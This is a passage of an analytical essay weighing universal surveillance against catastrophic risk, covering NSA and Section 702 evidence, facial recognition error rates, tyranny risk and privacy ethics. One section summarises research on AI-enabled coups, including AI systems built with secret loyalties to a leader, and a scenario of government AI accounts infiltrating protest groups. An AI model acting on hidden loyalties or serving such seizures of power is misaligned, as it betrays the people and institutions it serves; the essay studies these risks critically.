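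Newer evidence on targeted surveillance is more favorable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) covers a program that collects the communications of foreigners abroad whom analysts select individually. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, or one for every 24,000 people in the world. The board's staff concluded that it makes the United States safer, and credited it with helping to uncover an Islamic State-inspired plot to attack a concert in Europe in time for police to arrest the plotters.

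This is substantial evidence that surveillance can stop mass-casualty attacks, though the intelligence agencies supplied many of the examples themselves. There was also less oversight than in 2014. The staff issued the report without a full board, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

Both programs differ greatly from the High-tech Panopticon because they started from people or telephone numbers already under suspicion. Call records also cannot show someone assembling a weapon at home, so the telephone program's poor results are only weak evidence against cameras that could. Serious plots are also rare enough that even a good system might find little in seven years. Still, the telephone program's data on everybody added almost nothing to what investigators learned by following suspects. This may not hold for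 a loner who contacts nobody, since investigators would have no one to follow.

The National Research Council considered searching data about everyone for plotters whom nobody suspects, which is the task closest to the Panopticon's. It judged that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable. If analysts don't know what a threatening pattern looks like, they have to search for unusual ones. Most of these will turn out to be innocent, and the false leads will exhaust the investigators. Banks can detect card fraud because they have many confirmed cases to learn from and can clear up a mistake by contacting the customer. There are few confirmed cases of terrorism, and there would be none of an attack with a newly invented weapon.

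The committee was more hopeful about searching for known patterns, such as preparations that resemble those for an earlier attack. Even when terrorists learn to avoid these patterns, they have to replace proven methods with untried ones. This benefit would be larger for a weapon that takes skill and practice than for one that works the first time.

### What does AI change?

Both studies are more than a decade old, from a time when computers could interpret very little of what they recorded. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that this limit no longer protects people from surveillance. Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden story for the *Guardian*, recalls that the NSA had more data than it could handle and could point to little more than detecting a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. He argues that existing language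 models could combine many sources of intelligence, analyze them in real time, and advise the police whom to seize and where. He thinks only policy and budgets now determine whether all-pervasive surveillance is built.

He is probably right about the volume. Watching one person around the clock takes three people working eight-hour shifts, so human watchers alone could never watch everybody. AI removes that limit. It also weakens the National Research Council's point about missing examples, because an operator can describe a suspicious activity to a general-purpose model in words instead of supplying thousands of recordings of it. But the operator still needs examples to measure how often the model is wrong.

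The clearest public figures on accuracy come from a much narrower task, live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in a year. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct.

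The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the London error rate as 0.0003 percent, or about one false alert for every 330,000 faces. That is about 300 times lower than the 0.1 percent in the example above. A worldwide system with the same error rate that checked everyone once a day would still raise 24,000 false alarms a day, or nearly 9 million a year.

London's results also depend on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the only alert was wrong. The same problem would arise if one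 person in a million were a plotter. Among 3.5 million faces, there would be three or four plotters and about a dozen false alerts.

Recognizing a face is also far easier than detecting a plot. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes the people arrested as criminals who were already wanted, but someone planning a first crime is not on a watchlist. The figures leave out wanted people who walk past unrecognized, whereas a false alert is discovered when an officer stops the wrong person.

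Some errors may repeatedly affect the same people. The BBC reports that eight of ten false alerts in London involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, although the police say the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. If the imbalance is real, scanning the same people again would not average it out.

The IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 170 arrests in six months, and that the police credit them with a 10.5 percent fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. Crime in a single district can fall for other reasons. Even if the cameras caused the whole fall, a reduction that is useful against ordinary crime would not be enough against mass destruction, because the system would have to prevent nearly every attack.

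### Insiders and evasion

A plotter who knows about the cameras will plan around them, and the simplest way is to have a job in which activity that would otherwise look suspicious is normal. A virologist can do most of the work for an attack during legitimate research. Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings pilot, was where his employer expected him to be until he began the fatal descent. To stop an insider, monitors have to recognize the last step, when they have the least time to respond.

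Some attackers could work inside the surveillance system. One monitoring officer for every thousand people would mean about 8 million officers. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about eight of those officers would too, and they would know better than outsiders what the software overlooks. Screening would lower that number, and having several people review each alert would make it harder for one officer to dismiss it. Neither measure would help much against an engineer who could make the software ignore a particular activity everywhere.

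Outsiders could learn the system's weaknesses by testing it. Asking a wearer for an explanation is a humane way for a freedom officer to clear up a false alarm, but the wearer also learns what triggers an alert. A patient plotter could try harmless activities that resemble parts of the plan and keep only those that nobody asks about.

Covering the camera would be cruder, and the system could raise an alarm whenever a lens went dark. But lenses also get dirty and batteries run out. If one tag in a thousand failed on a given day, the police would have to check 8 million alarms without leaving any until the next morning.

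Evasion also undermines the figure of eight missed plotters, which is based on each plotter having a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping through. If somebody publishes a reliable way to fool the software, hundreds might get through in the same week. Until engineers fixed the flaw, the system's past average accuracy would be no guide to its current accuracy.

Still, evasion takes skill and patience, and most would-be attackers have little of either. Surveillance would catch many careless people who go undetected today. This would help most with weapons that are easy enough for careless people to use, if the police can arrive in time. It would help less with a pathogen that takes expertise to make, because the people who evade detection are likely to be the ones who can make it work.

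### Would anyone know whether it worked?

A year without an attack could mean that the system had stopped every plotter, that it had frightened them off, or that nobody had tried. Arrest counts would not be enough to tell, because they leave out plotters the police missed. To find out, the operators would have to stage plots of their own and count how many the system caught.

Such tests can rule out a bad system, but it takes many to show that a system is good enough. If the system catches all *n* staged plots, the operators can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of plots like those. They would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure to show a miss rate below one in a thousand, and 2.4 million to show a rate below one in 800,000, which is roughly what a pandemic agent would require. The results would apply only to the kinds of plot that the testers had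 thought of.

Governments might trust the system before anyone had established this. If it caught plotters regularly, they might see less need for secure laboratories, vaccine stockpiles and other protections that still work when detection fails. If they believed that it missed 0.1 percent of 8,000 plotters when it really missed 5 percent, they would be prepared for 8 attackers and face 400.

All these figures also depend on the system covering everyone. If 1 percent of the world's people lived beyond its reach, in a country that had refused to join or a region where the network did not work, about 80 of the 8,000 plotters would be among them, and better software could not detect those 80. That is ten times as many as the system would miss through error everywhere else, before counting any plotters who moved there to avoid it.

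## Who would control the surveillance, and could they become the greater danger?

Nobody, whether an attacker or not, could hide from the people who run a surveillance system without gaps. Those people might abuse it, or lose it to someone who would. Bostrom mentions in a note that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". The coup collapsed within days. A working surveillance network would probably have helped the plotters more than the briefcases did, because they needed to control their own population.

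Bostrom acknowledges that a pernicious ideology or interest group could capture a world government. He writes that this could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone malicious or merely panicked took power.

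### What ended earlier tyrannies?

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long a tyranny could last. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he writes that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse.

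Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were inherently short-lived or whether their short lives were a lucky accident. He thinks the answer depends mostly on succession. A regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it, and the surest way to keep them loyal is to isolate them from the rest of the world. But a totalitarian state with free rivals would fall dangerously far behind if it did that, so it has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, which demoralize them. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could isolate everybody. Caplan therefore regards movement toward world government as the greatest political danger, and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession as the greatest technological danger.

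The High-tech Panopticon, combined with a world government, would weaken all three causes of a regime's collapse. There would be no foreign army to defeat the regime, and its opponents could not meet or plan without being seen. Rulers who could watch every official all day would find it easier to remove an heir they distrusted. But watching people does not show what they will do once nobody has power over them. Mao Zedong purged Deng Xiaoping twice, for example, and Deng still came to power after Mao's death.

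Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three routes: a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

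Their argument applies to the Panopticon. If ordered to hunt for dissidents, any of its roughly 8 million monitoring officers might refuse or tell a journalist. As AI takes over more of their work, the system becomes cheaper and fewer people are in a position to refuse.

Ball describes a hypothetical scenario of this kind set in the United States. The federal government runs hundreds of AI-controlled accounts, which spend months building up a posting history and then join the private chat groups where protesters organize. By the time the protesters take to the streets, the government knows their plans and has loaded their faces into recognition systems. Ball thinks all the technology for this already exists. Courts, elections and foreign pressure would still constrain such a government, but a world government would not face foreign pressure.

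### Would a world state prevent catastrophes or cause them?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He points out that states committed the acts that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. No terrorist group has come near these figures. But for most of history only states had the means to kill on that scale, so the record is weak evidence about what individuals would do with the same means.

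Tabarrok's other arguments are about incentives. A state that exists to protect humanity has to stay in power to do so, so it will tend to treat its opponents as a threat to humanity. It may also suppress harmless innovations, because new industries create new centers of power, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe. It would want the most powerful weapons for itself, and Bostrom allows that a world authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to build one in secret. The Panopticon would also need an AI system that watches nearly everyone and can send the police after them, which Tabarrok considers a massive risk in itself.

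He adds that a government with the power to solve a problem often doesn't use it. Few states have a national carbon tax, for example, and most subsidize cars and fossil fuels. This is a strong reply to Bostrom's remark that effective global governance would make the solution to a safe first strike "trivial", because it would be trivial only if the people in charge wanted to solve the problem.

The other arguments are less convincing. Bostrom argues that surveillance combined with global governance would make it safe to continue research, so such a state would not have to enforce stagnation. A state without rivals might also have less reason to develop new weapons than today's states do. Tabarrok also expects at least 15 percent of people to resent and resist such a government, and suggests that executing the dissenters could be a catastrophe in itself. But he does not explain why a state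 that can watch and detain anyone would need to kill so many of them. He is more convincing when he points out that no known institution with this much power has been immune to capture by narrow interests.

### Comparing the expected losses

One way to weigh the two dangers is to compare their expected losses. On this approach, surveillance is worth having only if

*v* × *e* × *D* > *t* × *L* + *C*

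where *v* is the chance that a vulnerability of the relevant kind appears and would cause devastation, *e* is the share of that risk that surveillance removes, and *D* is the loss from devastation. On the other side, *t* is the chance of lasting tyranny that surveillance adds, *L* is the loss from that tyranny, and *C* is the everyday cost of the system. The chances *v* and *t* have to cover the same period, such as a century.

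Suppose *v* is 10 percent, *e* is 50 percent, the two losses are equal and the everyday cost is zero. Surveillance then removes 5 percentage points of risk, so *t* has to stay below 5 points. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | *t* must stay below |
|---|---|
| *v* = 10%, *e* = 50%, *L* = *D*, *C* = 0 | 5 points |
| The same, but *C* is 1% of *D* | 4 points |
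| The same as the first row, but *e* = 10% | 1 point |
| The same as the first row, but *v* = 1% | 0.5 points |
| The same as the first row, but *L* is ten times *D* | 0.5 points |
| The same as the first row, but *v* = 50% and *e* = 90% | 45 points |

No one can estimate these numbers well. Nobody has seen a black ball, so there are no past cases from which to calculate *v*. The value of *e* depends on a weapon that does not exist yet, and it could be close to zero for a pathogen if a single missed plotter is enough to cause a catastrophe. It would be lower still if, as Ćirković fears, oppression created new attackers. Even the sign of *C* is uncertain, because Bostrom lists benefits that could offset the burdens of surveillance and global governance, such as less crime, fewer wars between states and lower military spending.

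The ratio of *L* to *D* depends as much on moral judgment as on evidence. With a steady population of 8 billion and an average life of 75 years, about 107 billion people would live under a world tyranny that lasted a thousand years. If the tyranny harmed each of them about 1 percent as much as an early death would, the total loss would equal that of a devastation that killed 1.2 billion people and left survivors who rebuilt. Most people would probably think that life under Stalin was worse than that, which would make *L* larger than *D*. But if the black ball would kill everyone, *D* could easily be larger, since even a very long tyranny might end.

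For *t*, Caplan's chapter at least contains some numbers. In the passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts for a thousand more. That figure covers every route to such a government, so it is not an estimate of *t*. His two conditional figures are more relevant. He puts the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 percent if it falls to one. If unification caused the whole difference, it would add about 25 percentage points, five times the limit in the first row of the table. But some of the difference must come from how unification happens, since a country that conquered all the others would be more likely to become totalitarian than a federation formed by treaty. Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and he admits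 that his estimates involve guesswork.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, warn that such calculations make subjective guesses look scientific. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The inequality is open to the same abuse, since counting all future generations in *D* can justify almost any amount of surveillance, and counting them in *L* can rule out almost any. The formula is still useful for working out what a person has to believe to support surveillance. For example, anyone who thinks that surveillance adds 2 percentage points of tyranny risk, and that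 the two losses are equal, should support it only if *v* × *e* is above 2 percent.

The formula also doesn't show that *e* and *t* are connected. A system that leaves some countries out is less effective, but it is also less likely to produce a lasting tyranny, because it preserves places of refuge and free rivals. The strongest reason to monitor every country is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, but a system that monitors every country also has the highest risk of permanent tyranny.

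### Could starting early make tyranny less likely?

The first of Bostrom's two replies is that a well-intentioned project, begun in calm times, might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would otherwise begin in a crisis. If so, *t* could be negative. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a crisis leads governments to build universal surveillance in a hurry, and a 20 percent chance that the hurried system ends in lasting tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then 6 percent even if nobody starts early. If a careful project replaced the hurried one and carried a 4 percent risk, it would lower the risk of tyranny by 2 percentage points. But if the chance of a crisis project were 10 percent, the original risk would be only 2 percent, and the careful project would raise it by 2 points.

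The Patriot Act is evidence that governments legislate badly in a crisis. The United States adopted it 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and, as Cremer and Kemp note, it allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. They mean this as a warning against emergency powers, but it also supports Bostrom, since a law that Congress had debated at leisure in the 1990s might have contained better safeguards.

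His reply is weak because the crisis may come anyway, and frightened officials would then have a surveillance system already finished. In the first example, suppose a crisis would create a 10 percent chance that someone turns the careful system to tyranny. With a 30 percent chance of a crisis, this adds about 3 percentage points to the careful project's risk, bringing it to about 7 percent, compared with 6 percent for waiting. So the pre-emption argument works only if the safeguards would hold in an emergency, when people are most willing to give them up.

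Bostrom's second reply is that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in exchange for a general ability to stop Type-1 threats. That follows from the inequality if *v* and *e* are high enough, but he gives no figures for them. Caplan leans the other way because he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. This is sensible advice about problems like poverty, where a country can see how a policy works and change course, but it is much less reassuring about easy nukes.

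### From stopping bombs to policing protests

A government does not have to be tyrannical to use surveillance beyond its original purpose. The American Section 702 program exists to collect foreign intelligence, and it has helped police stop real plots. But a US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched the program's data for information on 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd. The rules worked to some extent, since officials reviewed the searches and the public eventually learned of them.

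*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament committee that documented many instances of democratic governments in Europe using spyware against their own citizens. Spyware companies generally market their products as tools against terrorists and serious criminals, but governments have also used them against journalists and opposition politicians.

A system built to catch people preparing mass destruction would be even better suited to catching dissidents, because dissidents are far more common. It could be useless against a pandemic weapon and still be very effective at repression. The detector in the earlier example finds 99.9 percent of its targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. If one person in a million is a plotter, only 0.1 percent of the people it flags are plotters. But if its operators use it to look for members of an opposition movement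 that 1 percent of the population has joined, and it is equally accurate, about 91 percent of the people it flags will be members. A repressive government can also tolerate many more mistakes, because it can miss many dissidents as long as it catches enough to frighten the others, and it may not care much about harassing innocent people.

Bostrom replies that his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly opposes. He adds that "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" must oppose them too, which gives extra weight to people with more power. A legislature could write such a limit into law, and technical safeguards might help enforce it. But large majorities have strongly disapproved of harmless behavior, including homosexuality and unpopular religious beliefs. And Bostrom's suggestion that the system could pay for itself depends on using it against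 ordinary crime.

Not every expansion is harmful. If a camera meant to detect bomb-making records a murder, few people would want the police to ignore it. But expansions that each look reasonable can together produce a system that the public would have rejected at the start.

### Who speaks for humanity?

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, thought the language of security could help humanity survive. His *Existential Security* (2020) proposes a policy framework for protecting humankind as a whole from threats of its own making. He argues that the national-security framework could make such threats worse. With nuclear weapons, for example, each state that arms itself for safety makes its rivals feel less safe.

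Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that calling something a security issue is a political act. Sears had used securitization theory, which studies how people justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a valued object. If the object is humanity, someone has to decide what humanity's interests are and which measures will protect them. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would make these decisions, and that powerful states would pursue their own interests in everyone's name. They point to the long record of violence that people have committed in the name of humanity and civilization, often against those they did not count as fully human.

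They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and it can pass. A risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, and it may never go away. This is a serious problem for surveillance based on the vulnerable world hypothesis. Governments are supposed to give up emergency powers when the emergency ends, but the next invention could always be a black ball, so the danger would never clearly be over.

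Hobson and Corry show that a claim to protect humanity can hide a claim to power, but this does not establish whether the danger is real. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders no matter who spoke for humanity, and somebody would have to organize the response. Hobson and Corry offer no alternative way of doing that. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (2025) is more practical, arguing that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. That would avoid the need for a new authority above states, but it would leave the existing powers in charge.

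Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to have the final say. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. They cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. The link may not be causal, because countries that grant more of these powers may differ in other ways. Cremer and Kemp also note that the people who control surveillance, such as those who run militaries, large technology companies and powerful states, often also develop the dangerous technologies. Surveillance of the most likely sources of catastrophe would therefore have to start with these people.

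Their remedy is to put policies for reducing existential risk to citizens' assemblies, and then to a wider public. They expect voters to reject extreme measures and to be more cautious than their governments, and they cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. This is good protection in calm times, but it may fail after an attack, when frightened voters might demand extreme measures themselves.

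Critics complained that the original 2021 version of *Democratising Risk* misrepresented Bostrom as an advocate of extreme surveillance and left out his qualifications. The 2024 version still calls surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* similarly complained that Tabarrok treats positions Bostrom merely analyzes as ones he advocates. The complaint is largely fair, because Bostrom says he offers no overall judgment. But Cremer and Kemp's worry remains, because Bostrom published his paper in a policy journal with a list of policy implications at the top, and an aspiring autocrat could quote the list and ignore the qualifications.

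### Rule by one dominant power

Bostrom remarks that a single dominant superpower could in theory be enough to stabilize the world, which would make the question of who controls the surveillance even harder. He adds that stabilization does not require the ability to act by fully legitimate means, but he leaves open whether other considerations would rule out acting without full legitimacy.

The case for a dominant power is mostly about speed. One government can act within days, while negotiations among nearly two hundred could take decades. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom went further in earlier work, arguing that some dangers would justify force against a sovereign state. If a country chose to develop a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and no international treaty controlled it, he wrote, the decision "must be interpreted as an act of aggression".

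A superpower would probably struggle to impose surveillance in a sudden emergency. To monitor everyone within days, it would already need sensors, data links and police partners in other countries. Those countries would have to agree to this in advance, or the superpower would have to dominate them already. Rivals with nuclear weapons would probably resist, and the struggle could cause the kind of war between states that Bostrom describes under Type-2a vulnerabilities. No one would be monitoring the superpower's own leaders and weapons scientists, either.

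Under global surveillance, people also lose the option of leaving. A dissident can flee an ordinary dictatorship if another country will take them in, and the threat that skilled people will leave gives governments some reason to treat them well. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that a world government could become a global tyranny "from which there may be no escape". The same warning applies to a superpower that controls surveillance everywhere. People outside that superpower would also have no vote in how it is governed, unlike the citizens of a democratic world government.

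### Can people consent to something they cannot be told?

Even a democratic government might be unable to ask for informed consent. In the easy-nukes story, it could not explain its emergency measures without giving the secret away. Bostrom recognizes this political obstacle and notes that when officials cannot explain the danger widely, the deadline for acting could pass before the public recognizes the danger.

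The public can't distinguish a government that is hiding a real danger from one that has invented it. Suppose that over some period there is a 1 percent chance that a government finds such a danger and asks for secret emergency powers, and a 5 percent chance that it asks for them dishonestly or by mistake. If it asks, the chance that the danger is real is about 17 percent. For the public to be 90 percent confident that the danger is real, true claims would have to be nine times as common as false ones. A government's record of honesty therefore affects how well it can protect people in an emergency.

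Distrust also makes secrets harder to keep. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, and the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Bostrom recounts that Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that when a few experts can declare a topic off-limits, the nuclear establishment can carry on as usual. This was a reasonable concern about the arms race, but if nuclear weapons were easy to make, one person who published the method out of such a concern could bring about the destruction of many cities.

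The history of nuclear secrecy gives some support to Morland. Cremer and Kemp argue that secrecy did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but weakened democratic control of the American military, and they note that the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Bostrom writes that the Soviet Union would have built its bomb within another year or two even without its spies in the Manhattan Project. A delay of that length could still be valuable if it gave people time to develop a defense.

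A legislature could reduce the problem by agreeing on a procedure before any secret exists. It could decide which judges and elected representatives would examine the evidence, how soon emergency powers would expire without a new vote, and when the government would have to publish its reasons. The public would then consent to the procedure, though not to the particular decision. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's critical findings on the bulk telephone program show that outsiders with access to classified files can reach an independent conclusion. But the board published them only after Edward Snowden had revealed the program. With easy nukes, a leak that explained the government's reasons could also reveal how to build the weapon.

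## Is it wrong to watch everyone even if it works?

Suppose honest officials run the surveillance, the law limits their powers, and they stop nearly every attack. Many of the practical objections would then disappear, but a person could still object that constant watching wrongs people even if nobody misuses the recordings.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have done the most to answer this objection. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups and has not kept up with technology that lets people affect the whole world. Their main remedy is moral enhancement, the strengthening of altruism and similar motives, by biological means if necessary. But Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, reports that they also think people should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. One of their premises is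 that harming people is easier than benefiting them, which *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) also defends. For example, a driver can kill several strangers in a few seconds but can rarely save several in that time. The few people who want to do harm therefore become more dangerous as technology makes everyone more powerful.

Huemer (2020) makes a similar argument in *The Case for Tyranny* and describes it as the hardest one for a libertarian to answer. Like Bostrom, he arrives at close monitoring of everybody by ruling out narrower restrictions and defenses, though he would watch government officials above all. He does not welcome this conclusion and ends by asking readers for a better idea.

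### Is there a moral right to privacy?

Persson and Savulescu deny that there is a moral right to privacy. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they define it as a right that other people not acquire and keep certain true beliefs about you. This definition leaves out how people get or use the information. A burglar who reads a diary violates property rights and a blackmailer wrongs the victim, but they think neither case shows that merely knowing something about a person can violate a right.

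They give several reasons for denying a right to privacy. People have duties only about what they can control, and nobody chooses to believe what is in front of their eyes. Property rights cannot explain a right to privacy, because a scanner might see through walls without touching them. Discomfort cannot explain it either, since a person could then gain rights over others "just by being extremely sensitive about what others think", as Sotala quotes them. Finally, the Christian idea of a God who knows everything and is morally perfect seems consistent, but it would not be if knowing people's secrets violated their rights.

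In *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2025) replies that the concept of God alone cannot settle the matter, because for any right, one can describe a being that would violate it. The right might also hold only between human beings. And if a perfect God could limit what he knows, he would do so whenever knowing more would violate someone's rights. The example would then show only that other considerations can override the right, which few people dispute.

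The two sides also disagree about staring. Persson and Savulescu argue that a brief look violates no right, and that it would be odd if the mere passage of time created one. In *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* (2021), Lundgren imagines a gust of wind blowing away a woman's clothes in the street. A passer-by who happens to see her does nothing wrong, but one who keeps looking does. By going out, she agreed to let people see her, but not to let them stare. Persson and Savulescu accept that staring is wrong in a case like this, but they argue that it is wrong because it takes advantage of her misfortune.

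Lundgren's account fits surveillance better, because people who walk down a street accept that strangers will notice them, but not that someone will follow them home and record every day of their lives.

Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, their argument does not justify the High-tech Panopticon. Their definition excludes means of the kind it would use, such as compulsory tags and sensors in people's homes. Persson and Savulescu also accept that a *legal* right to privacy can be justified. They argue that merely owning a weapon is not wrong, but that a state may restrict ownership because owners might misuse their weapons, and may ban stalking for the same reason. A legislature could restrict surveillance on the same grounds.

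Sotala objects that the book dismisses privacy in only four pages and never discusses one of its main benefits, that it lets people do harmless things for which others would punish them. The usual defense of surveillance is that privacy is a real right but gives way to the more important right not to be attacked, as a speaker puts it in a publication of the Centre for Independent Studies (2018), an Australian think tank.

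### A monitor that never makes mistakes

Persson and Savulescu also describe a perfect and honest system of surveillance called the God Machine, a computer that reads everyone's mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes the decision within nanoseconds, and the person never notices. It leaves lesser wrongs such as petty theft alone. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) concede that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, but think that preventing such crimes justifies it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that the loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

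The philosopher John Harris calls the machine horrific and compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he questions whether anything that takes away the choice to be good can count as a moral improvement. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from their smaller wrongs, and that laws already restrict freedom without making anyone a slave. An elected assembly could review what the machine prevents, although the machine would stop it from permitting the murder of innocent people. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017), Pugh notes that defenders of the "freedom to fall" also have to explain why it matters more than people behaving well.

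Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument about mass murder. The freedom to destroy a city is worth very little, and a system that removed only that freedom would leave nearly all of life unchanged. But the God Machine is a poor guide to real surveillance. It makes no mistakes and punishes nobody, and no human learns what it finds in people's minds. The Panopticon would send video from people's homes to an officer, and most of those people would be innocent.

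### Does surveillance discourage new ideas?

The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need "intellectual privacy" to think freely. New ideas are often half-formed, and some offend most people. People who expect to be watched will tend to keep to safe, conventional ideas. Freedom of speech is then worth less, because people have fewer unusual things to say. Keeping the surveillance secret would not avoid the problem for long, since people would probably find out.

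Schneier (2018), in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, argues that the most important reason to protect privacy is that society needs it to progress. Gay relationships were once illegal in most Western countries. People had them anyway, mostly in private, and over several decades the public came to see that they did no harm. If the police had been able to enforce those laws perfectly, public opinion might never have changed. Königs (2022) makes the related objection that surveillance enforces laws whose legitimacy is in doubt. *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* adds that all citizens have an interest in others' privacy, since dissent needs private space to develop.

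One reply is that an honestly run system would look only for preparations for mass destruction. This would answer Schneier and Königs if everyone could be sure of it. It is a weaker answer to Richards, because curiosity can look like preparation. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the system would have to look closely at people who experimented with electricity or asked odd questions about physics.

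Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that people who think everything is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer find refuge in anonymity. Sotala describes how this caution could grow, because when everyone can see that everyone else is behaving cautiously, behavior that used to be normal starts to look suspicious. He thinks the resulting unhappiness might outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks, which is a guess, and seems a bold one if each attack killed a million people.

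### Evidence on chilling effects

The best-known evidence comes from *Chilling Effects* (2016), in which the legal scholar Jon Penney examined whether people avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism after Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in June 2013. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. To check that the topics were sensitive, he had 415 internet users rate them, for example on whether they would delete their browser history after reading about one.

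Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 revelations and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them at June 2013. Comparing average traffic before and after would be misleading if traffic was already rising or falling. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports that he found an immediate drop of over 30 percent. Citizen Lab (2016), the research group where he was a fellow, reports that views fell even further for the topics that raters considered most sensitive.

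The design has weaknesses. The Signpost points out that the data covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. That shift can explain a gradual decline but not a sudden one, and Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole for comparison. It is harder to rule out the effect of other events, such as the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which probably increased interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations and could make the later drop look larger. The figures also count page views rather than people, so they cannot show how many readers stayed away.

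An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a much smaller effect, a fall of about 5 percent in Google searches for sensitive terms. The studies also differ on how long the effect lasted. The Washington Times (2016) quotes Penney as finding both an immediate decline and a change in the long-term trend, whereas Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that Google searches returned to normal after a few months.

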